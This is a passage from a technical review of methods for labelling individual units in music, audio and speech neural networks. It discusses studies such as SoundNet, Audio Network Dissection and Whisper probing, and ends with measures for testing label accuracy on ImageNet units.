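To see what a hidden unit $j$ stands for, they switched it on, kept all the other hidden units off, and calculated how much this changed the probability of a note in each cell $i$:

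$$\Delta_{ij} = \sigma(b_i + w_{ij}) - \sigma(b_i), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $b_i$ sets how likely the cell is to contain a note when every hidden unit is off, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the cell and the hidden unit. If $b_i$ is −3 and $w_{ij}$ is 1, turning the unit on raises the probability of a note from 0.047 to 0.119, a change of 0.072. Calculating this change for every cell gives a piano roll of the unit's influence.

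Kobayashi and Watanabe made such a picture for all 2,048 units. They saw short patterns of pitches, about as long as a sixteenth note, but no recognisable chords and hardly any typical melodic phrases. Yet the music the machine generated did contain chords, including E major and B major in succession. They suggest the machine may encode a chord through many units acting together. Their method would miss such a chord because it switches on only one unit at a time.

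The two Bach studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Liang and colleagues moved every chorale into C major or A minor before training, so the main dominant seventh in the major-key chorales is always built on G. Kobayashi and Watanabe instead trained on each section at 12 different pitches. Each weight in their machine belongs to one fixed pitch, so the same chord moved up a semitone reaches the hidden units through different weights.

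They also checked directly whether a transposed piece produces hidden activations similar to the original's. For two pieces, the average similarity between the original's activations and those of a version one semitone higher was 0.23 and 0.22. The similarity between either original and the transposed version of the other piece was slightly higher, at about 0.25. The piano rolls themselves showed much the same ordering, which suggests that the hidden layer mostly reflects which notes the inputs share.

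A layer can contain information about keys even where nobody has found a unit that responds to them. *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable* (Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham, 2026) describes simple classifiers trained on whole layers of Aria, a transformer trained on written music. The classifiers distinguished major from minor with up to 82 per cent accuracy, and picked the right key from 18 with up to 66 per cent.

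### Volume in a small synthesiser

Researchers can more easily separate labels that usually fit the same sounds when they control the input. In *Conditioning a Recurrent Neural Network to synthesize musical instrument transients*, Wyse and Huzaifah (2019) trained a recurrent network to imitate two artificial instruments. The user sets the pitch, volume and instrument, and the network produces the waveform one sample at a time. It has four hidden layers of 40 units each, so Wyse and Huzaifah could watch all 160 units at once.

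Almost every unit oscillated in time with the note, whatever its pitch, and almost none responded selectively to a particular pitch. The researchers had not expected this, because other audio networks develop units that respond to particular frequencies. For example, *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono, 2026) found that the responses of some units in a general-purpose audio model reflect musical pitch.

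In the first layer, most units oscillated more strongly as the volume rose, but in the last layer, some units responded most to a certain volume range. Unit 37 was most active at low volume, for instance, and units 15 and 23 only at high volume. These ranges were the same at different pitches, and whether the volume was rising or falling.

"Volume" can still mean either the user's setting or the loudness of the sound, which are practically the same during slow changes. To separate them, Wyse and Huzaifah cut the setting abruptly to zero, and the sound took a moment to die away. Unit 10 stopped responding at once, but unit 9 stayed active until the sound had almost disappeared. Unit 10 therefore seems to depend on the setting, while unit 9 follows the sound more closely. This is stronger evidence than a playlist can give, although it comes from a very small network and two artificial instruments.

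### A statistical test of 32 units

A more recent study used new recordings and a significance test to check its labels. Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, trained one network to recognise five genres and another to recognise five instruments. Each network takes 57 numbers calculated from a three-second clip, such as its tempo and average energy, rather than a spectrogram. The genre network reached 94 per cent accuracy and the instrument network 81 per cent. Das and Hitzler examined the 32 units in the last hidden layer of each network.

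Eight of the calculated properties each provide a pair of labels, such as slow and fast, soft and loud, or dark and bright. A clip is labelled "bright" if the centre of its frequency range is in the top quarter of the training data, and "dark" if it is in the bottom quarter. Clips in between get neither label.

They then labelled each unit in four steps.

1. Find the unit's highest activation on the test clips. Clips that reach at least 60 per cent of it are positive examples, and those at or below 20 per cent are negative examples. Leave out the rest.
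2. Search for a combination of words that covers the positive examples and excludes the negative ones, such as "bright and not rich".
3. Take new clips that fit the label. The label is confirmed if at least half of them reach 60 per cent of the unit's highest activation on the new data.
4. For each confirmed label, use further clips to test whether those that fit it activate the unit more than those that don't.

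The last step uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the clips by activation and checks whether those that fit the label rank higher than expected by chance. The test doesn't require the activations to follow a particular distribution, which helps because many may be zero.

| Network | Units | Confirmed in step 3 | Also significant in step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genres | 32 | 9 | 7 (21.9%) |
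| Instruments | 32, of which 4 were never active | 10 | 9 (28.1%) |

If all the labels were meaningless, about one of the 19 tests would be expected to succeed by chance at the usual 5 per cent level. Sixteen succeeded, so most of the confirmed labels are informative about their units. The rates are a little lower than the 30 and 45 per cent that Das and Hitzler quote from two studies of image networks.

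The results for individual units are less reliable because each percentage in step 3 comes from only ten clips. Three of the confirmed genre units had five successes and four unconfirmed ones had four, so a single clip could have reversed the result for any of these seven. Unit 12 in the genre network shows how unstable such small samples are. Its label, "crisp and smooth", succeeded on seven of ten clips in step 3, but the difference in step 4 was far from significant (p = 0.56).

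Passing both steps also doesn't make a unit a detector, because Step 3 measures only recall. Precision also depends on how often the unit is active on other clips. In the instrument network, unit 20's label, "loud and smooth", passed both steps, but the unit was active on 50 per cent of the matching clips and 30 per cent of the others. If one clip in ten is loud and smooth, out of 1,000 clips the unit is active on 50 that fit the label and 270 that do not, a precision of about 16 per cent.

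The words are also close to the network's input. "Bright" is a range of values of one of the 57 numbers the network receives, so a match shows which inputs drive the unit more than a concept the network has built up. The vocabulary has no words for genres or instruments, so a unit that responded to cellos could only get a label such as "dark and smooth". Das and Hitzler acknowledge that the words only approximate what people hear and that other thresholds might give other labels.

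### Why music is hard to label

Network Dissection can compare an image unit's active region with the outline of an object because objects in photographs usually have outlines and hide what is behind them. Sounds in a recording add together, so the same patch of a spectrogram can contain a kick drum, a bass guitar and the left-hand part of a piano piece. An outline around the drum would also enclose the other two.

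When two properties of the music often occur together, it is easy to mistake a unit's response to one for a response to the other. *Exploratory Analysis of a Large Flamenco Corpus* (2018) describes a network that detects hand-clapping in flamenco recordings. One of its filters was highly active in passages without clapping, but only because those passages have less energy at high frequencies and the filter responds to quiet parts of the spectrogram. Another loud, high-frequency sound in place of the clapping would presumably make the filter inactive too.

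Many musical concepts also depend on what came before. An onset is a change from one moment to the next, and a cadence is a sequence of chords whose meaning depends on the key. A label for a cadence has to specify when it begins and ends, and a unit in a recurrent network may become active only once the sequence is complete. Comparing activations with labels moment by moment could miss such a match, and averaging them over a whole track could hide it, because a two-second cadence has little effect on a three-minute average.

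Chords raise a further problem because one name covers many sets of notes. A major chord can start on any of 12 pitches, and Lin and Xia (2026), in *From Isolated Feature to Orbits*, argue that the concept lies in the relation between the 12 versions. They used sparse autoencoders, second networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features. Earlier work, such as *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025), mostly interpreted these features one at a time. Lin and Xia instead trained autoencoders on the same music at different pitches and linked each feature to its counterpart a semitone higher. In two music models, they found rings of 12 features corresponding to the 12 major chords, and similar rings for minor chords. If a model represents chords this way, a search for one "major chord" unit will fail even though the model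 distinguishes major chords.

It is even harder to tell whether a unit responds to genre, because a genre combines instruments, rhythms, ways of singing and recording habits, and a unit that responds to any one of these may look like a genre unit. *Sample-level CNN Architectures for Music Auto-tagging Using Raw Waveforms* (2017) describes a network with gates that turn channels up or down. In the first block, the gates had high values for classical music and low values for metal because classical recordings tend to be quieter and the gates were evening out the volume. Dieleman's subgenre units could also have simple explanations, and playing the same tracks at equal loudness would show whether loudness is one of them.

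A genre may also involve different units at different moments. In *Music Circuit*, Yu, Ma and Xia (2026) studied YuE2, a model that writes a score for a set of lyrics and then turns it into audio. They had it set the same lyrics in five styles, including metal, funk and country. They could read the style from the model's activations at every position they examined in the score, but the units that contributed most to the style barely overlapped between positions.

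Yu and colleagues then looked for the components that mattered over the whole score. For each style they selected 392 units and 168 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, and made a similar selection for the next stage of generation. They changed the activations of these components while the model generated music, without naming any style in the prompt. An automatic judge recognised the intended style in 133 of 150 songs, compared with 113 when the prompt named the style and 34 when they changed the same number of randomly chosen components. In this model, a unit labelled "metal" based on one passage might contribute little to the style a few bars later.

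## How are units in sound and speech networks matched to sounds?

Everyday sounds are often easier to name than musical events, because most have a source people can point to, such as a dog, a tap or a crowd. Video records the source and the sound together. Two early studies used this pairing to train sound networks without labels and to show what the units respond to.

Aytar, Vondrick and Torralba (2016), in *SoundNet*, trained a network on the soundtracks of two million Flickr videos. Two image networks calculated how likely each video's frames were to show various objects and scenes, and the sound network was trained to produce the same probabilities from the raw waveform alone. To find out what units in its last hidden layer respond to, Aytar and colleagues took the sounds that activated a unit most and published the accompanying video frames. The frames suggested that some units respond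 to chirping birds or cheering crowds.

That layer feeds directly into outputs that stand for visible things, so its units may group sounds that go with similar pictures, even if the sounds themselves differ. This explanation fits the results of a classifier for 50 everyday sounds, which was right 74 per cent of the time when it used activations from a middle layer and 64 per cent when it used those from the last hidden layer.

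### Judging a sound by its picture

In *Look, Listen and Learn*, Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017) trained a network to decide whether a video frame and one second of sound come from the same moment of the same video. One part of the network processes the frame, another processes a spectrogram of the sound, and each ends in 512 units. For a selection of sound units, they showed the frames that accompanied the five sounds that activated each unit most. In a network trained on videos of 34 kinds of action, some units seemed to match a single action, such as fingerpicking a guitar or playing a bass guitar. In one trained on Flickr videos, units seemed to match water, wind, crowds and babies' voices.

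Some units also responded to sounds similar to the ones they were labeled with. The "tap dancing" unit also responded to someone tapping a pen, and the "saxophone" unit sometimes responded to a trombone. Arandjelović and Zisserman call these reasonable mistakes for a network that receives only one second of sound. But the "tap dancing" label may itself be the mistake, since "a series of sharp taps" would cover both dancing and pen tapping. The activation maps support this reading, because they showed the separate steps of tap dancing over time.

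To check whether these matches were luck, the researchers counted the actions with at least one matching unit, defined as a unit for which at least four of the top five sounds came from videos of that action. The trained sound network had matching units for 11 of the 34 actions, and an untrained network had them for 1. When three out of five was enough, the counts were 20 and 3. If the actions were equally common and each unit's top five sounds were random, about four actions would pass this looser test, so the untrained network did no better than chance.

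Video frames can still be a misleading guide to what a unit responds to. Some of the frames for the "concert", "crowd" and "male voice" units had no visible connection with the label, although the clips did contain the right sounds, so anyone judging by the frames alone would reject these matches. Frames can also suggest a match that is wrong, which is harder to notice. Bowling videos in the collection often have loud music playing, so a unit that responds to loud music could have five bowling alleys as its top frames and look like a unit for falling pins. The count of matching actions has the same weakness, because its labels describe what people are doing in the video and not the sounds. Listening to the clips is a better check, and Arandjelović and Zisserman put the sounds for 16 of the Flickr units online.

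### Turning sounds into captions

Wu, Lin and Weng's *AND* (2024) introduced Audio Network Dissection, which labels units automatically, using text in place of both the pictures and the listener. It probed units with ESC-50, a dataset of 2,000 five-second clips covering 50 kinds of everyday sound, such as church bells, snoring and breaking glass.

1. An audio captioning model, SALMONN, describes every clip in words.
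2. For each unit, the program collects the captions of the five clips with the highest activation and the five with the lowest.
3. A language model, Llama 2, lists what the five highest have in common, and separately what the five lowest have in common.
4. The program deletes any point on the first list that closely resembles a point on the second. The remaining points form the unit's summary.
5. If the user wants a short label, the program chooses one from a list of concepts by comparing each concept with the captions.

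The last step works like CLIP-Dissect, except that CLIP matches the concepts to captions instead of images. The unit's label is the concept whose match scores across all the audio clips are most similar to the unit's activations. CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP, can compare words directly with sounds, but Wu and colleagues preferred captions because models that connect text and sound have been trained on less data.

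The fourth step removes points that apply to clips in general. In one example, both lists included the absence of background noise, so the program deleted it. This check is weaker than the comparison with similar images in FALCON and Contrastive Semantic Projection, because the five lowest clips may have nothing in common with the five highest. If a unit responds to loud sounds and its top clips are all barking dogs, a comparison with five quiet insects would leave both "loud" and "dog" in the summary, whereas a comparison with quiet barking would remove "dog" and keep "loud".

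Captions can also introduce errors. One unit's top clips were church bells, an alarm clock, a creaking door and two recordings of clapping, but its summary mentioned a croaking frog. The label from the concept list was "bell-ringers crucifying", and CLAP produced "steam rushing".

### Output units with a known label

As with CLIP-Dissect, output units provide a test with known answers, here the 50 sounds. Wu and colleagues tested three transformers. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST) was trained on labelled sounds throughout. The other two were versions of BEATs, a network that first learned by filling in hidden parts of recordings. Further training on labelled sounds then changed the whole network in the fine-tuned version, but only the output layer in the frozen version.

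| | AST | BEATs, fine-tuned | BEATs, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own accuracy | 95.0% | 89.8% | 84.8% |
| Correct labels, using captions | 100% | 76% | 58% |
| Correct labels, using CLAP | 96% | 74% | 46% |
| Correct labels, language model chooses | 72% | 52% | 16% |

Captions worked best for all three. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower scores for BEATs to its less accurate classification. When the network misclassifies a clip, the wrong output unit is active, which misleads the program.

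Each figure is the best result from five similarity measures, and the choice of measure made a large difference. For AST, captions gave 100 per cent with one measure, 80 per cent with ordinary cosine similarity, and 2 per cent, no better than guessing, with SoftWPMI, which had worked best in CLIP-Dissect. The best measure for AST was not the best for either version of BEATs. Nobody knows the right label for a hidden unit, so researchers cannot choose a measure by checking which one gives the most correct labels. The 100 per cent is therefore closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy to expect for hidden units.

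### Ratings for hidden units

Wu and colleagues also rated descriptions of 120 hidden units, ten from each of AST's 12 layers. They listened to each unit's top five clips and scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the description fitted most of them. The summaries averaged 3.49, the labels chosen through captions 3.24 and those chosen through CLAP 2.73. They had first tried online workers, but the results were unsatisfactory, probably because it is hard to put into words what several sounds share.

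Wu and colleagues judged their own method, which invites bias, but they published the clips and ratings so that others can check them. The scores also need a baseline, because random words scored 2.61 in the CLIP-Dissect study, only slightly below CLAP's score here, though the raters and the task were different. Summaries have a further advantage because they include statements that are true of almost any clip. The summary with the frog, for example, began by saying that all the clips are recordings of sounds. The raters heard only the top five clips, so even a perfect score would support only the peak claim. In their music study, Das and Hitzler did test their labels on new recordings.

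The choice of clips also affects the result. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, used captions and summaries to study Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound. They ranked clips by the average activation multiplied by the share of moments at which the activation is above zero. For example, a clip with an activation of 300 at one of its 100 moments and zero at the rest has an average of 3 and a score of 0.03. A clip with a steady activation of 2 has a score of 2, so it ranks higher despite its lower average. They then compared the resulting names with the labels of another sound collection. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.60 with this ranking and 0.42 with the average alone.

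In the same study, experts rated the names of individual variables in the model 2.13 out of 5 on average, and the names of sparse-autoencoder features 4.29. This suggests that good captions do not help much when a variable responds to a mixture of sounds. But the gap is probably larger than the difference between typical units and typical features, because the pipeline named only the 5,000 features whose top clips were most alike. The individual variables also came from the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a transformer adds to, rather than from the feed-forward units researchers usually inspect.

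### Removing the units named after a sound

Wu and colleagues tested whether the labels help explain how a network works. For each of the 50 sounds, they set to zero every unit whose summary named that sound, then measured how far the network's confidence fell on clips of that sound and on all other clips. They compared these drops with those from removing 3,000 random units.

| Network | Units removed | Fall on the target sound | Fall on other sounds |
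|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 2,808 matched | 10.73 | 6.83 |
| AST | 3,000 random | 13.52 | 13.48 |
| BEATs, fine-tuned | 2,677 matched | 2.00 | 0.51 |
| BEATs, fine-tuned | 3,000 random | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| BEATs, frozen | 2,906 matched | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| BEATs, frozen | 3,000 random | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In AST, removing matched units harmed recognition of the target sound more than recognition of other sounds, so the labels carry some information about what the units contribute. But removing random units harmed recognition of the target sound even more than removing matched units did, so the matched units are not the most important ones for recognising it. The random selection may have included more units that help with every sound. A selection with the same number of units from each layer would help to test this.

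The fine-tuned BEATs gives much better evidence that the network uses its matched units. Removing matched units lowered confidence on the target sound almost four times as much as removing random units, while the two removals had about the same effect on other sounds. In the frozen version, the difference between target and other sounds nearly disappeared. Wu and colleagues suggest that other units can more easily replace the removed ones in that version.

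None of these results comes from testing a single unit. The program labelled about 55,000 units in AST and removed about 5 per cent of them at a time. Across the 50 sounds, this implies that the average unit's summary named two or three sounds. Removing the "water drops" units from the fine-tuned BEATs also sharply reduced its confidence on flushing toilets and pouring water, which suggests that many of these units respond to water sounds more broadly.

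The method also depends on the summaries. When Wu and colleagues instead chose units by their three best labels from the concept list, AST's performance fell no more on the target sound than on the others. So although these labels were right for every output unit of AST, they were of little use for finding the hidden units that matter for a particular sound.

### Loudness, pitch and abstract qualities

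Wu and colleagues divided the many adjectives in the summaries into basic ones ("loud", "high-pitched", "clear" and "high-quality") and abstract ones, which were all the others, such as "dramatic" and "repetitive". They then removed the AST units whose summaries had the most adjectives of one kind or the other. Removing units with basic adjectives always lowered accuracy more than removing units with abstract ones, by over 10 percentage points when they removed a tenth of the units. Removing only the units with one particular basic adjective had a much smaller effect. They conclude that the network identifies sounds by combining basic qualities.

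This is plausible for a network that has to name sources of sound, but the comparison with random units weakens it. Removing units with many basic adjectives was usually only slightly worse than removing random ones, and was no worse when 2 per cent of the units were removed. Most of the contrast therefore comes from the "abstract" units, which mattered less than average. Perhaps the language model uses words like "dramatic" when the top clips have too little in common for a more specific description. "Clear" and "high-quality" may also describe the recording more than the sound.

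The label "loud" has better support. About 41 per cent of AST's units had the word in their summaries, and the top clips for these units were louder on average than those for the other units. Units labelled "high-pitched" also tended to have top clips with higher frequencies, though the difference was smaller.

### How training changes the units

Wu and colleagues also used the captions to compare the three networks layer by layer. They sorted the sentences from all the captions into 11 groups of similar meaning, such as traffic noise or repetitive high-pitched sounds. They counted a unit as interpretable if at least four of its top five captions had a sentence in the same group.

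In AST, the share of units that failed this test fell from the early layers to the deep ones. In the frozen BEATs, it stayed about the same across layers. The fine-tuned version was in between, with the share falling in its deeper layers. The number of adjectives per summary followed a similar pattern. Wu and colleagues conclude that supervised training gradually narrows what units respond to, while self-supervised training leaves them responding to a mix of sounds. The trends were the same with the top 10 or 20 clips and with a collection of music sorted by genre.

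The two versions of BEATs provide the best evidence, because they share an architecture and early training. But the supervised training used the same 50 categories as the probe clips. Units trained to separate those categories should look more consistent on those clips, but might not on others. A unit could also pass the test for the wrong reason, because four captions that describe the recording quality as good could fall in the same group. Self-supervised training can also produce specific units. In a general-purpose audio model trained this way, Kawamura and colleagues later found units specific to nearly every class they tested.

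### Speech sounds in Whisper

In speech, the sound a unit responds to may last only a fraction of a second, so even a short clip contains many candidates. *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper* (EllenaR, 2023) addressed this by making each clip louder around the moment when the unit's activation peaks. The study used 10,000 two-second clips and the smallest version of Whisper, a model that turns speech into text.

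EllenaR labelled 40 of the first 50 units in one feed-forward layer by listening to the clips that activated each unit most. Most of the labels were speech sounds, such as "m", "st" or "th", but two units responded to white noise and one to the sound of a microphone. The other 10 units had no clear label. EllenaR found nothing a listener could recognise in the first two layers, and suggests that units there respond to frequency patterns instead.

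As with image units, the top clips alone made some audio units look more specific than they are. Unit 1 seemed to respond to "j", "ch" and "sh", and unit 3 to a hard "c" or "q". But clips with lower activations contained other sounds, so EllenaR classed both units as polysemantic.

### Starting from the property instead of the unit

Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2023), in *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, started instead with a property, such as the speaker's gender, and searched for the units that help predict it.

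For each recording, they averaged every unit's activations over time, which gives a list of numbers $z$. They then trained a linear classifier on these lists. If $\theta_t$ is its list of weights for answer $t$, the probability of that answer is

$$P(t \mid z) = \frac{e^{\theta_t \cdot z}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\theta_{t'} \cdot z}}$$

The classifier has one weight for each unit and each possible answer. Chowdhury and colleagues ranked the units by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign, because a unit that is reliably inactive for female speakers is as informative as one that is reliably active. To test the ranking, they kept 20 per cent of the units, set the classifier's other inputs to zero and measured its accuracy again. The table gives the results for a convolutional network with 11,100 units, trained to identify Arabic dialects. The last column shows the accuracy of always giving the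 most common answer in the training data.

| Property | All units | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.1% | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| Language (7) | 86.0% | 65.4% | 58.8% | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| Arabic dialect (5) | 55.6% | 52.8% | 34.0% | 22.3% | 23.1% |
| Type of recording (3) | 93.9% | 88.6% | 87.5% | 41.0% | 32.1% |

The ranking clearly matters for dialect. For gender, random units do as well as the top ones, so the information is spread throughout the network. The poor results for the bottom units are weaker evidence than they appear, because these units have the smallest weights. A classifier that receives only them gets little signal, even if they contain useful information.

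Training a new classifier on the selected units is a fairer test. With the top 5 per cent, or 555 units, it identified gender correctly 98.7 per cent of the time, and with a random 5 per cent, 94.7 per cent. A small group of units is therefore enough to identify a speaker's gender, but the information isn't confined to the top units, since a random group of the same size did almost as well.

Unlike labelling by top examples, this method uses every recording, including those with moderate activations, and can detect a property that no single unit reveals. But it needs labelled recordings, and it doesn't show what else a unit responds to. A unit's weight also depends on the other units. If two units always have the same activation, giving both a weight of 1 produces the same predictions as giving one a weight of 2 and the other 0, so two equally informative units can end up far apart in the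 ranking. Penalties on the weights can favour one solution over another, but then the ranking partly reflects the penalty.

A unit can also rank high for several properties. In a network trained to recognise speakers, about 40 per cent of the units selected for voice identity were also selected for gender. Chowdhury and colleagues treat this overlap as a sign that units have several meanings. But knowing who is speaking usually means knowing their gender, so these units differ from one that responds to two unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

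The ranking also does not show that the network uses these units, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. They removed units only from the input to the classifier they added, whereas Wu and colleagues removed units from the network itself.

### Which study was first?

Wu and colleagues claimed too much when they wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet interpreted acoustic models at the level of single units. Dieleman had made playlists for single units in 2014, and SoundNet and *Look, Listen and Learn* followed within three years. In 2023, EllenaR labelled units in Whisper, and Chowdhury and colleagues described their work as the first fine-grained study of units in speech networks. Wu and colleagues also made a narrower claim, that they had built the first system that automatically describes audio units in ordinary language. This is consistent with the earlier work. Dieleman and EllenaR labelled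 units by ear, and Chowdhury and colleagues worked from a fixed list of properties.

### Groups of units

If hundreds of units carry the same information, a group may match a sound better than any one unit does. In *Localizing Auditory Concepts in CNNs*, Gautam, Tapaswi and Alluri (2024) looked for such groups in a convolutional version of CLAP's audio encoder. They matched classes of music and human speech sounds to clusters of units within a layer, and measured how much each cluster helps distinguish its class from the others. Their scoring method needs only a few thousand recordings.

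The size of the group seems to depend on the network. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* (2026) compares seven audio encoders using sparse autoencoders. In a transformer version of CLAP, the evidence for a label was concentrated in about eight features on average. Speech encoders spread it over more features, which were also more mixed.

A group can include a whole layer, with each unit contributing a different amount. *Investigating Auditory Concepts in Deep Neural Networks* (Gautam, 2026) reports that the middle layers of an AST trained only to classify genres also contained information about instruments. Adding the pattern of activations for a guitar made the network more likely to classify a recording as rock or metal, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The pattern for a piano, which is common in many genres, had no consistent effect. This is direct evidence that the network uses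 information about instruments to choose a genre, even though no single unit has to represent the guitar.

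## How accurate are the labels when they are tested on all the data?

Most of the labels described so far, for both images and sounds, fit the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. Gale and colleagues tested how well such labels fit the other inputs. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of 5,210 units. Of these units, 233 were in the last convolutional layer (conv5) and the rest were in the two fully connected layers above it (fc6 and fc7).

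Leaving out the misclassified photographs probably makes the units look slightly better than they are. If AlexNet misclassified a photograph of a butterfly, its butterfly units may well have barely responded to it.

### One butterfly unit, several scores

The unit with 59 monarch butterflies among its top 60 photographs, which gives it a precision of 0.98, is number 1199 in fc6. It also does well on class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), which compares the average activation for one category, $\mu_A$, with the average for all other photographs, $\mu_B$:

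$$\text{CCMAS} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\mu_A + \mu_B}$$

The unit scores 0.92. Its average activation is 39.2 for butterflies, which implies an average of about 1.6 for everything else.

Gale and colleagues show that a unit with a high CCMAS can be a poor detector of its category. A unit that is active on only one photograph scores a perfect 1 for that photograph's category, even though it misses the rest of the category. One real unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, although the most common category among the photographs that activated it most was orangutans. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9.

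Stricter measures gave much lower scores. The strictest requires every photograph in a category to activate the unit more than any photograph outside it. Some units in small recurrent networks trained to remember words met this standard, but none of the AlexNet units did. A less strict measure is the share of photographs in the category that activate the unit more than any photograph outside it. The best unit scored 8 per cent, again for monarchs.

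Unit 1199's recall of 5 per cent at the threshold set by its top 60 photographs is less damning than it sounds, because 60 photographs can't contain more than 4.8 per cent of 1,241 butterflies. A lower threshold gives the unit a fairer chance. For each unit, Gale and colleagues therefore also found the category and threshold with the highest informedness:

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

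Specificity is the share of photographs from other categories that stay below the threshold. Guessing gives an informedness of 0, and perfect detection gives 1. Unit 1199 reaches 0.82, and the best unit, which also responds to monarchs, reaches 0.91. Yet Gale and colleagues report that over 99 per cent of the photographs above these thresholds are not monarchs. The lowest such share for any unit was 96 per cent.

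### Why rare categories produce so many false alarms

Much of this effect comes from the rarity of monarchs, which make up only 0.17 per cent of the photographs. Suppose a unit is active on 90 per cent of the monarchs and on only 5 per cent of the other photographs:

| | Monarchs | Other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 1,117 | 36,015 |
| Not active | 124 | 684,280 |

The unit's false-positive rate, the share of non-monarch photographs that activate it, is 5 per cent. But 97 per cent of the photographs that activate it (36,015 of 37,132) do not show monarchs. In a collection with equal numbers of monarch and non-monarch photographs, the false-positive rate would be the same, but only about 5 per cent of the photographs that activate the unit would not show monarchs.

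Gale and colleagues use "false alarm rate" for two different quantities. They define it as the false-positive rate, but their figure of over 99 per cent is the share of photographs activating the unit that are not monarchs. That figure can't be the false-positive rate, because a unit that is active on 99 per cent of the other photographs would have an informedness of at most 0.01.

Even as a share of active photographs, the figure seems slightly too high. Unit 1199 has an activation of zero for 72 monarchs, so its recall is at most 94 per cent at any threshold above zero. Its informedness, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, is 0.82, so its false-positive rate is at most about 12 per cent. At most 98.7 per cent of the photographs above the threshold are then not monarchs. The correction is small, but this share is very different from the unit's false-positive rate.

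Part of the criticism still holds. A false-positive rate of 12 per cent would mean that the unit is active on about one in eight of the photographs that don't show monarchs. A unit with 90 per cent recall would have to be active on fewer than one in 640 of them for most of the photographs that activate it to show monarchs. No threshold can include the 72 monarch photographs with zero activation without also including every other photograph. The claim that unit 1199 is a monarch detector is therefore false in a collection like ImageNet.

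The unit is still informative. In the invented example, a photograph that activates it is about 17 times as likely to show a monarch as one picked at random. Gale and colleagues conclude that unit 1199 responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other categories. That description is reasonable and compatible with a network that recognises monarchs by combining many such units.

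They also examined units that Network Dissection had matched to buses, using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, including 300 from the three bus categories. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses had no buses among its 100 most activating photographs. In a VGG-16 trained on scenes, one of the two best units had 45. Its average activation was 132 for buses and 16 for other photographs, but it was active to some degree on 64 per cent of the others.

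These results may somewhat understate the labels' accuracy, because ImageNet gives each photograph a single category. A photograph of a street with a bus may be categorized as "traffic light", and would then count as a false alarm. Network Dissection avoids this problem by using outlines of everything in the picture. Still, unlabelled buses are unlikely to explain all 100 of the GoogLeNet unit's top photographs.

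### Can people recognise what the units respond to?

Gale and colleagues also tested the images that activation maximisation produces. For each of 3,299 AlexNet units, they used a generator network to make 100 images that activate the unit strongly, and showed all 100 together to five or six people. The participants said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, named it.

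| Layer | Units | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Name matches the top photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23% |
| Output | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95% |

The last column covers only units with at least 80 per cent "yes" answers. It gives the share of these units for which the name people gave the picture matched the category of the photograph that activates the unit most. For the output units, the two nearly always matched. Fewer than 5 per cent of the hidden units had consistently recognisable pictures, and the names people gave those pictures usually didn't match the category of the top photograph.

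The instructions partly explain why so few hidden units passed. Participants learned to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a unit with a clear picture of fur or stripes would fail. The result therefore shows that few hidden units yield pictures of a familiar thing. It does not show that few can be described. In the scene-trained AlexNet that Bau and colleagues studied, people gave valid descriptions of 194 of the 256 units in the same layer, but they saw real photographs and could name textures and colours.

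### Comparing the activations with the concept

Unit 1199 scores 0.98, 0.92, 0.82 or 0.05 depending on the measure, so it matters which measure to trust. Oikarinen and colleagues address this by writing every test of a label in the same form. For each of $N$ probe inputs, $a_i$ is the unit's activation, and $c_i$ records whether the concept is present. This can be 1 or 0, or the share of raters who think it is present. A score is then a rule for comparing the two lists. The correlation, for example, is

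$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of a list and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. The correlation is high when the activation is above average mainly on inputs that contain the concept. It uses the size of each activation, so a strong response counts for more than a faint one.

The framework covers 18 measures and the tests used in 19 earlier studies. It separates four choices that those studies often made together: the measure, the source of the concept labels, the level of detail (such as whole images or single pixels) and the probe dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues add that researchers should not test a label on the data that produced it.

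They then propose two checks on the measures themselves. Each takes a label that fits a unit well and makes it worse in a known way.

- The Missing Labels Test removes half of the concept's labels at random, as if the label were too narrow.
- The Extra Labels Test adds labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, as if the label were too broad.

If a set of 10,000 photographs has 10 that show dogs, and a unit is active on exactly those 10, the label "dog" gets a perfect score of 1 on every measure in the table below. The Missing Labels Test removes the label from five of the dog photographs, and the Extra Labels Test adds it to ten other photographs. A useful measure should give a lower score in both cases. The last two columns show how often the score fell by more than 0.001 when Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real units in image and language networks.

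| Measure | Example: missing labels | Example: extra labels | Real units: missing labels | Real units: extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.50 | 1 | 99% | 0% |
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 46% | 100% |
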